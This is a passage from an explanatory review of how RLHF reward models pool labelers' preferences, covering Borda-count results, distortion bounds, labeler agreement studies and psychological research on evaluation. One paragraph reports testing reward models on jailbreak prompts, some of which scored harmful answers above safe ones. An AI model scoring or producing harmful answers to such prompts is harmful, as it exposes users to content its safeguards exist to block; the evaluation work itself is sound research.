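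Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe the Borda count as an output's percentile in a labeler's own ranking of all the outputs, averaged over all labelers. An answer that a labeler finds catastrophic can't drop below the bottom of their ranking, so extreme preferences count for less than they would in an average of values. This hurts the students who need the grant. But it also limits the influence of people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues think catering to such people could be quite dangerous.

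A simulation tested the theorem on options numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. For options at 0.8 or above, half the labelers valued the option at twice its number and half at zero, so the average value still equaled the number. The fitted scores followed the Borda count closely and departed from the average values. By Borda count, the divisive option at 0.9 only ties with the uncontroversial one at 0.4.

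#### When pooling does cancel differences

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the score ranks outputs by their average value if people's departures from that average are independent from one output to the next and follow the same distribution for every output, apart from some unusual distributions. This makes precise the idea that pooling cancels individual differences when those differences amount to random noise of equal size around every answer.

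Real tastes could violate both halves of the condition. A labeler who likes one short answer probably likes others too, so the labeler's departures from the average are not independent. An answer about abortion probably divides people more than an answer about spreadsheets, but the theorem compares answers to the same prompt, and two answers to the same spreadsheet question may well be about equally divisive.

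A reward model can also sometimes infer seemingly hidden context from the prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. In one half of the dataset, labelers had picked the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The team intended a model trained on both halves to confuse the two criteria. But most prompts in the second half were attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, so the model could infer from the prompt which criterion applied. To make the model confuse them, the team had to use OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion.

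The team then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The combined model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on harmlessness and 52% for one trained only on helpfulness. The failed first attempt is more useful for understanding why one score works. The network gives each answer a single number, but it can weigh qualities differently for different prompts, so disagreement between criteria causes problems only when the prompt doesn't determine which one applies.

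### An incentive to misreport

Under the Borda count, people can sometimes get a result they like better by lying about their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward models inherit this weakness. In the example with rankings A, B, C (60%) and B, C, A (40%), the larger group wants A to come first, but B does. Members of that group already pick A every time, so they can't raise its score, but they can lower B's by claiming to prefer C to B. If all of them do so, B's Borda count falls from 0.7 to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A comes first with 0.6. Slightly more than a third of the group lying is enough to put A first. The smaller group can't put B back in first place, because it already ranks B first and A last. But if the whole larger group lies, the smaller group can also claim to prefer C to B. C then comes first with 0.7, which the smaller group prefers to A coming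 first.

Changing the voting rule would not entirely remove the incentive to lie. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any rule for picking one of three or more options without using chance gives someone a reason to lie in some situation, unless a single person decides or some options can never win. In practice, the risk depends on who supplies the comparisons. Paid contractors gain little from steering a chatbot, but users who rate its answers on a political question might have more reason to try.

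### When each pair has one label

Earlier researchers had shown that reward models violate most of the requirements that social choice theorists place on voting rules, and Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works despite this. One requirement, Condorcet consistency, is that the Condorcet winner must come first whenever there is one. Another, pairwise majority consistency, is that if the majority's choices between all pairs form a single ranking, the rule must return that ranking. The scores in the 60–40 example violate both, because the majorities rank the answers A, B, C and the scores rank them B, A, C.

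Their result assumes that each pair has exactly one label, which is common because a second label would double the cost. Every recorded preference is then 0% or 100%, and the Borda count is the share of comparisons an answer won. A Condorcet winner won all of its comparisons, so no other answer can equal its score. If the results form a ranking of five answers, the answers have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and their scores reproduce the ranking. Under this assumption, reward models meet both requirements.

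The population's Condorcet winner can still lose, because the guarantee covers only the recorded labels. Suppose the developers in the 60–40 example draw a new labeler at random for each of the three pairs. A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, and B wins both of its own with probability 0.4 × 1 = 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the three labels form a cycle and all the answers get the same score. So A, the Condorcet winner, comes first less often than B, even though the theorem's assumption holds exactly. If one labeler judges all three pairs, as when the InstructGPT contractors ranked several outputs for a prompt, the scores reproduce that person's ranking, so A comes first 60% of the time.

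There are two further reasons to doubt that this theorem explains much of RLHF's success. First, when the labels form a perfect ranking, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores widen, so the size of the gaps depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores, not on what the labelers reported. Yet the next stage of training uses those gaps. Second, the theorem treats each prompt separately. A real reward model generalizes from many similar pairs, on which different labelers disagree, so in effect it again fits fractions such as 60%. Where it does so, the fit behaves more like a Borda count than a record of which response won each comparison.

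Xiao and colleagues also caution that the consistency is "largely incidental", because it results from a limit on cost. As a remedy, they suggest that developers who collect several labels per pair take a majority vote on each pair and fit the scores to the winners only. This ranks answers by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule) and puts A first in the 60–40 example. But a majority vote discards even more information about strength of preference, so B would still win in the case where 20% of labelers care ten times as much as the rest.

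They also question whether a text generator should aim for a winner at all. If 60% of people prefer one of two answers, a system that always gives that answer ignores the other 40%. It could instead give each answer as often as people prefer it, 60% and 40% of the time. Turning fitted scores into probabilities does this whenever the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences exactly. Xiao and colleagues show that when the model doesn't fit, this method fails their test of fairness between groups.

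### How far the average can fall short

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much people can lose when the score misses the best answer. They divide the highest average utility that any permitted policy could give users by the average utility of the policy that a training method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can reach in any population. A method with a distortion of 2 always gives users at least half the average utility they could have had.

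The model puts each user's utilities between 0 and 1. Each user follows a Bradley–Terry model, picking A over B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where u is that user's utility. Here β measures how decisive users are and is separate from the β that sets the KL penalty. If a user picks an answer with utility 0 over an answer with utility 1 in 1% of comparisons, β is log 99, or about 4.6.

Randomness in people's choices can help, because people are less consistent about things they care less about. On this scale, the earlier example has B worth 0.1 to 80% of users and A worth 1 to the other 20%. With β at 4.6, the first group picks B only 61% of the time, while the second picks A 99% of the time. B therefore wins 49% of comparisons overall, and the score slightly favours A, which is also better on average. When the same users chose without error, the score favoured B.

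Some loss remains unavoidable. The logistic curve flattens out at large differences, so very strong preferences show up in people's choices as only somewhat strong. Gölz and colleagues imagine a small minority who value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and all others at the same tiny amount. If that amount is chosen correctly, choices between any two answers split 50–50. With β at 4.6 and a minority of 1%, the special answer has an average utility of 0.01 and each of the others about 0.0043. No method that sees one comparison per user can tell which answer is special, so with many answers it can do no better than guess.

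This argument gives (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)) as a lower limit on distortion. Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't use a score, attains this limit exactly. It looks for a policy whose outputs win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted policy. For RLHF, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of that lower limit, provided that nothing ties the new policy to the starting one and developers draw the two answers in each pair independently. In their analysis, direct preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF.

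| β | Chance of picking a worthless answer over a perfect one | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 12% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 1% | 2.34 | 5.50 |

Nash learning has a distortion of 2.34, which Gölz and colleagues call quite reasonable for a worst case. At that distortion, users get at least 43% of the best possible average, while RLHF guarantees them only 18%. Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF grows at least linearly and at most quadratically with β.

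Developers do limit how far the policy moves, and with a KL limit the worst case for RLHF is much worse. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β, while that of Nash learning stays the same. A version of their construction with β at 4.6 has three answers:

| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of users | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of users | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A gives users an average utility of 0.21 and B only 0.04, and users pick A over B about 70% of the time. But suppose nearly all the comparisons in the dataset involve C. A wins 4.6% of the time against C and B wins 4.9%, because the few users who like B pick it almost every time. So B gets a higher score than A. This would do no harm if training could move the policy to C, which has the highest score and is the best answer. But if the starting policy almost never produces C, the KL limit prevents that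 move. Training then selects B over A, which gives users about a fifth of the utility they would get from A.

The example requires a large mismatch between the answers that labelers compared and those the starting policy produces. Stiennon and colleagues kept the policy near the text their reward model had learned from, which should reduce the mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of RLHF can be when the comparisons come from the starting policy. They show that the distortion can have no upper limit if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. All these bounds are for the worst possible population and don't estimate the loss in a real one.

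The same mathematics applies to Arena's ranking of AI models, which also comes from a Bradley–Terry fit to votes by people with different purposes. Gölz and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked model could be far less useful to the average user than one ranked below it. They are particularly concerned that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, because the ranking depends on which models voters compare.

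### What pairs conceal about the labelers

Pairwise data alone are not enough to sort labelers into types and fit a score to each, which might otherwise avoid these problems. Raheja and Pochhi report a proof that when labelers differ, no finite set of pairwise preferences can identify the distribution of their types, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more answers.

Pairwise comparisons can't always distinguish populations with different rankings. For example, half the labelers in one population might rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In a second population, half might rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so even unlimited comparisons from anonymous labelers would look the same, although everyone's second choice is B in the first population and C in the second. Asking each labeler to rank all three answers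 would distinguish the populations.

The obstacle is partly how developers process the data. A contractor's ranking of nine outputs contains information about that person's type, but splitting it into 36 separate pairs removes the link between that person's choices. Recording who made each choice would preserve some of that information. Gölz and colleagues note that an elaborate method could escape their lower limit on distortion by using the connections between one user's choices. The limit otherwise applies only to methods that satisfy a further condition. Developers can also fit several scores or a range of scores for each output, but the standard procedure does neither.

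### Why one direction can be enough near the start

These results allow a policy to change without limit, or consider worst-case populations. Training usually makes modest changes to a system that already writes competent answers, and in that case a much simpler argument applies. That argument is an illustration, not a finding about real labelers.

Each answer can be described by a few features, such as accuracy and warmth, measured by how far they depart from a typical answer of the starting policy. A labeler's overall judgement may be a complicated function of these features, but if the function is smooth, it is approximately a weighted sum near the starting point, just as a small patch of a curved surface is nearly flat. The weights are the slopes of the function at that point. The logistic curve is also nearly straight for small differences. Under Gölz and colleagues' model of choice,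 the split between two nearby answers therefore reflects the average of people's weights, and a single score can recover that average near the starting point.

Suppose one group of labelers gives accuracy a weight of 3 and warmth a weight of 1, and another group of equal size does the reverse. Their weight vectors are (3, 1) and (1, 3). The cosine of the angle between them is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.6, so the angle is about 53°.

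The difference between two answers can be drawn as an arrow from the second to the first. A group prefers the first answer if the arrow points within 90° of the group's weight vector. The two groups disagree only if the arrow falls in one of two wedges, each 53° wide, on opposite sides of the circle. If all directions are equally likely, this happens with probability 2 × 53/360, or about 30%. The groups therefore agree on about 70% of pairs, although one group cares three times as much about the first feature as about the second, and the other group does the reverse.

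The average of the two vectors is (2, 2), which points in the same direction as (1, 1). It makes an angle of about 27° with each group's vector, so the pooled score agrees with each group on about 85% of pairs. It matches both groups on every pair where they agree, and matches each group on half of the pairs where they disagree. No other score could do better on average across the two groups, because any choice on a disputed pair is wrong for one of them.

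Training on the pooled score would also benefit both groups. For a small step of a given length, each group gains in proportion to the cosine of the angle between the step and its own weights. That angle is 27° for both groups, and its cosine is 0.89, so each group gets 89% of the improvement it would get from a system trained for it alone.

The argument fails when people want opposite things. If two groups have weights (3, 1) and (−3, 1), they agree on only 20% of pairs. When the groups are equal in size, the pooled direction is (0, 1), which gives no weight to the feature both groups care about most. Political slant might be such a feature. When one group is larger, the pooled direction moves toward that group's weights.

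How good the pooled score looks also depends on which pairs labelers see. With weights (3, 1) and (1, 3), the groups disagree whenever one answer is more accurate and the other is warmer by the same amount, and they agree whenever one answer is better in both respects. The pooled score would therefore look useless on a dataset of difficult trade-offs and nearly perfect on one where most pairs contain a plainly worse answer.

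A feature's weight can also change from positive to negative as answers move further from the starting point, since more detail may improve a short answer and spoil a long one. The KL penalty only partly protects against this, because it measures closeness in probabilities, not in features. A refusal and a full set of instructions may both be likely answers to the same prompt, even though their features differ greatly. Some judgements also change abruptly, as when a single invented citation makes an answer worthless.

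With many features, the result depends even more on how alike people's weights are. If each person's weights on a hundred features were independent of everyone else's and as likely to be negative as positive, most pairs of people would have weight vectors nearly at right angles. Two such people would agree on about 50% of randomly chosen comparisons, and the average of everyone's weights would be close to zero. A single direction is enough only if people's weights share a large common part, and the rate at which labelers agree is evidence of whether they do.

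## How often labelers agree with one another

When two people judge the same pair of AI outputs, they typically pick the same one 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. This is evidence that labelers' preferences have something in common. Their remaining disagreement limits how well any score can predict their choices, because one prediction can't match two people who disagree.

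### Rates in the early datasets

Stiennon and colleagues report that in OpenAI's first experiments with summaries, in 2019, labelers agreed with the researchers at low rates and preferred summaries that copied text from the original. The 2019 team suspected that labelers were checking mainly for copying because it was quick. Labelers who share a shortcut will also agree with each other, so high agreement among labelers does not prove that they share a view of quality.

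Stiennon and colleagues supervised their own labelers much more closely, and other developers soon published rates for more general tasks.

| Project | Whose choices | How developers chose the labelers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Two labelers | Paid training, then minimum speed and agreement with researchers | 72% |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 | A labeler and a researcher | The same | 77% |
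| Reddit summaries, 2020 | Two researchers | Members of the team | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two training labelers | Screening test | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Two held-out labelers | Same suppliers, no screening test | 77.3% |
| Anthropic conversations, 2022 | A crowdworker and a researcher | Mainly the quality of their own writing | About 63% |

In the 2020 project, the two rates involving researchers cover only summaries from one small model. They have margins of 2 and 4 points, so labelers may not really have agreed with researchers more than researchers did with each other. Anthropic's figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which its researchers suspected were unrepresentative.

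Each project used different outputs, which alone can change the agreement rate a great deal. Researchers on the 2020 project agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% of the time when one came from a model and the other from the person who wrote the post. Labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% to about 85%, but that range reflects differences in skill as well as difficulty.

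### How data collection changes the rate

Labelers agree partly because developers tell them what to value. Stiennon and colleagues told labelers to give the most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, then to clarity and accuracy, and the least to style. During training, labelers also learned which summary the researchers had picked in some comparisons, and why. A score fitted to the labelers' choices will therefore partly recover the researchers' own priorities. Anthropic let its crowdworkers rely largely on their own intuitions about what was helpful or harmful, which may help explain their lower rate of agreement.

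Screening doesn't always increase agreement. Ouyang and colleagues tested applicants for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and skill at spotting harmful outputs. The labelers who passed agreed with each other less often than the held-out labelers, who had not taken the test. Perhaps people chosen for noticing different things disagree more, but the two groups may also have judged different outputs. Labelers were also told to skip prompts with very unclear tasks, which removed some likely disagreements.

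Dropping ties has a more predictable effect, which is to raise the agreement rate. Suppose labelers have no preference on a quarter of pairs and agree 80% of the time on the rest. If they must always choose, they agree by chance on half of the first group, and the overall rate is 72.5%. If the developers count only pairs on which both labelers have a preference, the same opinions give a rate of 80%. Stiennon and colleagues left out comparisons in which either person was indifferent. Anthropic excluded comparisons in which the crowdworker had chosen the weakest available strength of preference, and its rate was still low.

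Stiennon and colleagues tried removing labelers who often disagreed with the others, and their reward model did not get better. Labels that people gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them still helped.

### What 72.6% agreement allows

Let p be the share of labelers who would pick the more popular output in a pair. Two labelers drawn at random agree if both pick that output or both pick the other, so

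chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A predictor without information about who is judging, such as a reward model, is most accurate when it always predicts the more popular output, and it is then right with probability p.

If all pairs split people in the same proportion, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that about 84% of labelers choose the more popular response in each pair, so the best predictor is right about 84% of the time. But the agreement rate would also be 72.6% if labelers were unanimous on about 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. The best predictor would then be right on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the others, or 72.6% overall.

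Every other mixture of pairs gives a result between these two. The chance of agreement on a pair is never greater than p, so the best accuracy can't be lower than the agreement rate. The upper limit follows because p² + (1 − p)² curves upward, so agreement rises if p varies between pairs while its average stays the same. For a given agreement rate, the average of p is therefore highest when p is the same for every pair.

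So the best single score can predict at most 84% of these labelers' choices, and at least 72.6% if the majorities contain no cycles. Ouyang and colleagues found that reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labelers whose data was not used in training, which is much closer to this range than to 100%.

With several labels per pair, the two extreme patterns become distinguishable. Four labelers per pair would produce these results:

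| Pattern behind 72.6% agreement | All four agree | Three against one | Two against two | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair splits 84 to 16 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 84% |
| 45% unanimous, the rest evenly split | 52% | 27% | 21% | 73% |

Even splits are nearly twice as common under the second pattern, although about half of the pairs get a unanimous verdict under both.

Stiennon and colleagues report a result that favours the first pattern, at least for summaries. On pairs with enough labels, a single labeler agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three labelers agreed with them 77% of the time. If researchers judge like additional labelers and every pair splits people in the same proportion, the majority of three should reach about 78%. If the pairs are instead a mixture of unanimous verdicts and even splits, the majority's rate should stay at 72%. They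 report no margin of error, but the result suggests that in most disputed pairs, more people would prefer one summary than the other, and a few more votes would show which.

### Mistakes and lasting differences

Even if we knew how labelers split on every pair, we would not know why they disagreed. When 84% of labelers prefer one answer, the other 16% may have misread it, or they may want something different and would choose the same way again.

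For example, suppose labelers belong to two equally large camps. Everyone agrees on about 45% of pairs, and the camps always take opposite sides on the rest. The agreement rate is again 72.6%, with the same pattern of unanimous verdicts and even splits. A predictor that knew each labeler's camp would be right every time, whereas knowing who the labelers were would not help if they chose at random on the disputed pairs.

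When the researchers on the 2020 project discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. Many of their differences must have been mistakes, where one person had overlooked something and could accept it once somebody pointed it out. But colleagues may also give way to each other in discussion, and these researchers shared a definition of a good summary. Discussion might settle much less among strangers who disagree about whether a chatbot should joke about religion.

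*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case against treating disagreement as mistakes. It draws on the individual judgements behind two datasets that had previously been released only with combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each compared directly by four labelers. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five labelers who rated both answers from 1 to 5, and the difference between the ratings served as the preference.

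Labelers disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. The 39% may not reflect worse agreement than the earlier rates, because the share of pairs with any disagreement grows with the number of labelers. At InstructGPT's agreement rate, about half of all pairs would divide a panel of four.

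Zhang and colleagues also report a weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and that penalizes large differences more than small ones. It was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, so agreement was well above chance but far from complete. These values can't be converted into percentages like those in the earlier table.

#### What the disagreements were about

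To find out why labelers disagreed, the team read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed the causes. A pair could have more than one cause.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |
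| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One answer refuses, the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because of limited ability | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In HelpSteer2, labelers mostly disagreed about how to present an answer, what the user had asked for, or how much an error mattered. They very rarely disagreed about what an AI system should refuse. Such disagreements were more common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's collection of attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. How much labelers seem to disagree about morals therefore depends on which prompts developers include in the dataset.

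Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than labelers' mistakes, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. They inferred the causes from the texts. They didn't ask labelers to judge a pair again or check whether a person who chose one short answer usually chose short answers, so a difference in length may only have made a pair hard to judge. They also classified only disputed pairs, so the table doesn't show whether differences in length are more common in those pairs than in pairs labelers agreed on. The list does rule out that most disputes arose because some labelers missed errors in the answers.

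### How scores behave when people are divided

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two answers that split labelers evenly should get equal scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. Reward models gave closer scores to answers that most labelers called equally good. For a model trained on every MultiPref label, the average predicted chance that a labeler would prefer the higher-scoring answer fell from 67% on pairs with strong agreement to 58% on agreed ties. But when labelers were divided, the gaps between scores were about as wide as when they agreed that one answer was better.

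The team then tested whether a narrow gap between a pair's two scores could signal that labelers were strongly divided. They compared one divided pair with one high-agreement pair at a time and checked how often the divided pair had the narrower gap. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the single-score models were right 40% to 49% of the time.

A reward model can score one response clearly higher than another even when labelers are split between the two. Training then pushes the policy toward that response as if nearly everyone had preferred it. Majority voting makes this worse because it removes the minority's labels before training, but the problem remained when reward models were trained on every label.

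On MultiPref, a model that predicts both an answer's average score and how much people's judgements of it vary raised the success rate of the warning to 61.5%. It predicted individual choices with 66.4% accuracy, almost the same as the best ordinary model's 66.3%. Developers therefore couldn't tell from accuracy that a model had missed the disagreement.

#### Twenty-five judgements per item

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected many more judgements per item. It used 50 open-ended requests, such as requests for a motto or a metaphor, because these have many acceptable answers. For each request, 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers, and 25 people rated each of 15 single answers from 1 to 5. People comparing a pair could also say that the two answers were similar or that it was hard to tell which was better. Altogether, 2,296 people supplied 31,250 judgements.

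Labelers' opinions often varied widely, and on some pairs all five options on the form got nearly equal support. The team chose requests without a single right answer, so these results don't show how divided labelers are over ordinary requests.

They then compared the average human ratings with the scores from six reward models. The correlation across all 750 answers was 0.33, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. This may understate how well the models judge answers, because the test combines answers to 50 requests, and comparisons don't set a common zero point for scores across requests. A model could rank the answers to every request correctly and still do badly on the combined list.

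Jiang and colleagues report that reward models match people less well on disputed answers, however one defines disagreement. In their figures, though, the drop for reward models is clear only on a small number of answers, and only under some definitions. On the 30 most disputed answers, the correlation was close to zero under three of their six definitions, 0.15 and 0.21 under two others, and 0.38 under the last. With so few answers, chance alone can move a correlation by almost 0.2. On the 120 most disputed answers, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.36.

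The correlation also dropped among answers with similar average ratings. It could fall to 0.10 when the team picked the most similar 40% from all the answers together, but it stayed near 0.30 under most methods when they picked them separately for each request. Some drop is expected from any predictor, because when answers are almost equally good, much of the difference between their average ratings is due to which 25 people happened to rate them.

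### Country, politics and personal taste

These figures don't show how much disagreement depends on labelers' country or politics. Zhang and colleagues classified disagreements by what the answers contained, not by who judged them. Jiang and colleagues recorded nationality, age and ethnicity, but they compared models with average ratings rather than comparing groups of people. About 85% of their participants came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and all were fluent in English. Each participant gave about 14 judgements on average, which is not many for detecting an individual's taste.

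A better test would compare agreement between labelers from the same country with agreement between labelers from different countries. If the two rates were almost equal, country would explain little of the disagreement. Researchers could then check whether each labeler consistently favored certain kinds of answers, such as brief ones. This would require a dataset that identifies labelers, includes many choices from each, and has people from several groups judge the same material.

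PRISM, a dataset released in 2024, links preferences to 1,500 individual participants from 75 countries. But participants wrote their own prompts, so those who chose differently had often discussed different topics. The median participant had six conversations.

The Community Alignment dataset fits the requirements better. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median labeler completed 26 conversations. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, including Hindi, French, Italian and Portuguese. Researchers can therefore compare people who saw the same prompt and follow one person across many prompts.

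Labelers can only disagree about differences they see. If a model's answers to a question about raising children all recommend the same degree of strictness, comparing them won't reveal that parents disagree about strictness. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that answers sampled in the usual way are too alike for training methods to learn what people prefer. The dataset therefore uses candidate answers generated by a method that makes them differ.

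Jiang and colleagues found that different models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that much of the measured similarity arises because the models are answering the same prompt, and that the original study collected no human answers for comparison. They leave open whether the effect is real, and their criticism does not address how much people disagree about the answers. If the answers are as similar as Jiang and colleagues believe, agreement rates in ordinary datasets could make people's values look more alike than they are.

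### Do most pairs differ in plain competence?

Agreement rates limit how much can be explained by pairs in which one answer is plainly worse. Two labelers agree at least half the time on any pair, so an overall agreement rate of 72.6% means that everybody chooses the same answer on at most 45% of pairs.

But people sometimes choose carelessly. If labelers answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues once assumed, they will agree on about 90% of the plain cases, and the upper limit on the share of plain cases rises to 56%. For the held-out labelers, who agreed 77.3% of the time, the limit is 67%. So most pairs could be plain cases, but the share would reach these limits only if all the remaining pairs split people evenly.

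The summaries of Stiennon and colleagues don't seem to follow that pattern. If every pair had been either a plain case or an even split, and labelers had occasionally answered at random, the majority of three labelers would have agreed with the researchers about 74% of the time. The actual figure was 77%. Many pairs probably fell in between, with most people preferring one summary and a sizeable minority preferring the other.

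Competence still matters a great deal. Agreement was highest when the two summaries came from sources of different quality. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that a person's judgement of whether an answer is correct matches their judgement of its overall quality almost perfectly. But two people who both want correct answers may still choose differently, because one may miss an error or they may disagree about how much it matters. Errors played a part in 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2.

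The explanation is weakest for the comparisons that later training depends on. A reward model has to rank outputs from a single policy, which tend to be similarly competent. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries from one trained policy, even the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time.

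## Psychological studies of shared judgement

Psychologists and neuroscientists have gathered evidence, mostly outside AI, on whether one person judges unlike things on a single scale and whether different people's judgements match. Agreement rates alone can't answer the first question, because two labelers can often pick the same answer without either having a scale in mind. Even a person who does have a consistent scale may not share it with anyone else.

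### Good and bad in the meanings of words

In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood devised the semantic differential, a way to measure what words mean to people. In *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957), Osgood, George Suci and Percy Tannenbaum describe a study in which 100 students rated 20 concepts, including "mother", "sin", "tornado" and "symphony". The students placed each concept on 50 seven-point scales between opposite adjectives, such as good–bad, strong–weak and fast–slow.

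The team then used factor analysis, a method for finding a few dimensions that account for the correlations among many ratings. If concepts that people rate as kind also tend to be rated as clean, honest and beautiful, one dimension can stand in for all four scales. The largest dimension ran from good to bad. The team called it evaluation, and it accounted for about 34% of the variance in the ratings. The next two, potency (strong or weak) and activity (fast or slow), accounted for about 8% and 6%. Evaluation therefore made up more than two-thirds of the variance that the three factors explained, though they left about half of the total variance unexplained.

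The 34% partly reflects the choice of adjectives. Osgood's team had asked students for the first adjectives that came to mind when they heard common nouns, and "good" and "bad" came up most often. A list with many near-synonyms of "good" will produce a large evaluation factor. The team also found that an adjective's relation to goodness can change with the thing people are rating. For example, "soft" may be praise for a pillow but criticism of a judge.

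Osgood later repeated the work with teenage boys in more than 20 language communities, using adjectives collected in each language, and again found evaluation, potency and activity. The communities shared these dimensions but did not always rate the same noun the same way on them. For example, two communities can both rate things as good or bad but disagree about whether the police are good. The replications are therefore strong evidence that people everywhere have an evaluative scale, but much weaker evidence that they share values. Researchers have since looked for similar evaluative directions inside language models.

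### The halo effect

Ratings of different qualities can also correlate because a good impression of one quality influences people's judgement of the others. Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their subordinates' physique correlated at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 with their ratings of intelligence, leadership and character. He thought these correlations were too high to reflect the men's real traits.

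Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson tested the effect experimentally in 1977. They showed 118 students one of two interviews with the same college instructor, who spoke English with a European accent. He behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most students who saw the warm interview found his appearance and accent appealing, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. The students denied that their liking for him had affected these ratings.

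A labeler could likewise believe that a well-written answer is more accurate than it is. A single score could then predict the labeler's choices, even though the labeler never weighed accuracy against style. To distinguish this halo effect from weighing, researchers could show labelers answers with the same facts but different polish. Polish would raise the accuracy ratings if there is a halo effect, but only the overall rating if labelers are weighing one quality against another. The difference matters because a labeler influenced by the halo effect could regret the choice after checking the facts.

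### A common currency in the brain

People choose between things as different in kind as a film and a game of tennis. Economists describe such choices as if people measured both options in a single quantity, utility, and chose the one with more. Some neuroscientists think the brain really does this, and they call the quantity a common currency.

In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) reviewed 13 experiments that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of nerve activity. Participants chose, expected or received rewards. Some experiments used only money, while others added food, drink, attractive faces, reputation or relief from pain. Researchers estimated from each person's choices how much they valued each reward, then looked for places where brain activity rose and fell with that value. The places with the closest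 match lay near each other across the 13 experiments, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain.

Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 fMRI studies and also found that activity in this region increased with value. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, offered people a choice between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw or heard described. A program trained to estimate a lottery's value from brain activity in the visual trials could also do so in the spoken trials.

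Activity in the same region doesn't establish a common currency, because the region could represent each kind of reward in its own units. Levy and Glimcher therefore proposed a stricter test. If someone finds $2 and a snack equally desirable, the two offers should produce equal activity. By 2012 two experiments had produced results of this kind. In one, people traded money for time looking at attractive faces, and the other used certain and risky offers of money and food. All 13 experiments included money, which people have practiced exchanging for other things all their lives.

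*The orbitofrontal cortex, food reward, body weight and obesity* describes an experiment in which a taste in the mouth and warmth on the hand produced brain activity scaled to the same range. The paper concludes that the brain represents different rewards on a common scale but does not convert them into a common currency, because it must still represent which reward is on offer in order to obtain that reward.

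#### Critics and a reply

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may make most choices without computing values. Researchers infer value from choices, so anything else that influences choices, such as attention, will also correlate with value. In a 1999 experiment with monkeys, neurons responded weakly to option B when it was paired with a better option A, and strongly when it was paired with a worse option C. This pattern fits a record of preferences better than a single scale of value, on which B would have the same value in either pair. *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions* adds that earlier studies had not checked whether other models of choice explained the neural activity better.

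Hayden and Niv suggest testing whether neural value is additive. Neurons that encode amounts of value should respond the same way to two new 0.1 ml offers of juice together as to one 0.2 ml offer. In 2021 they knew of nobody who had run such a test.

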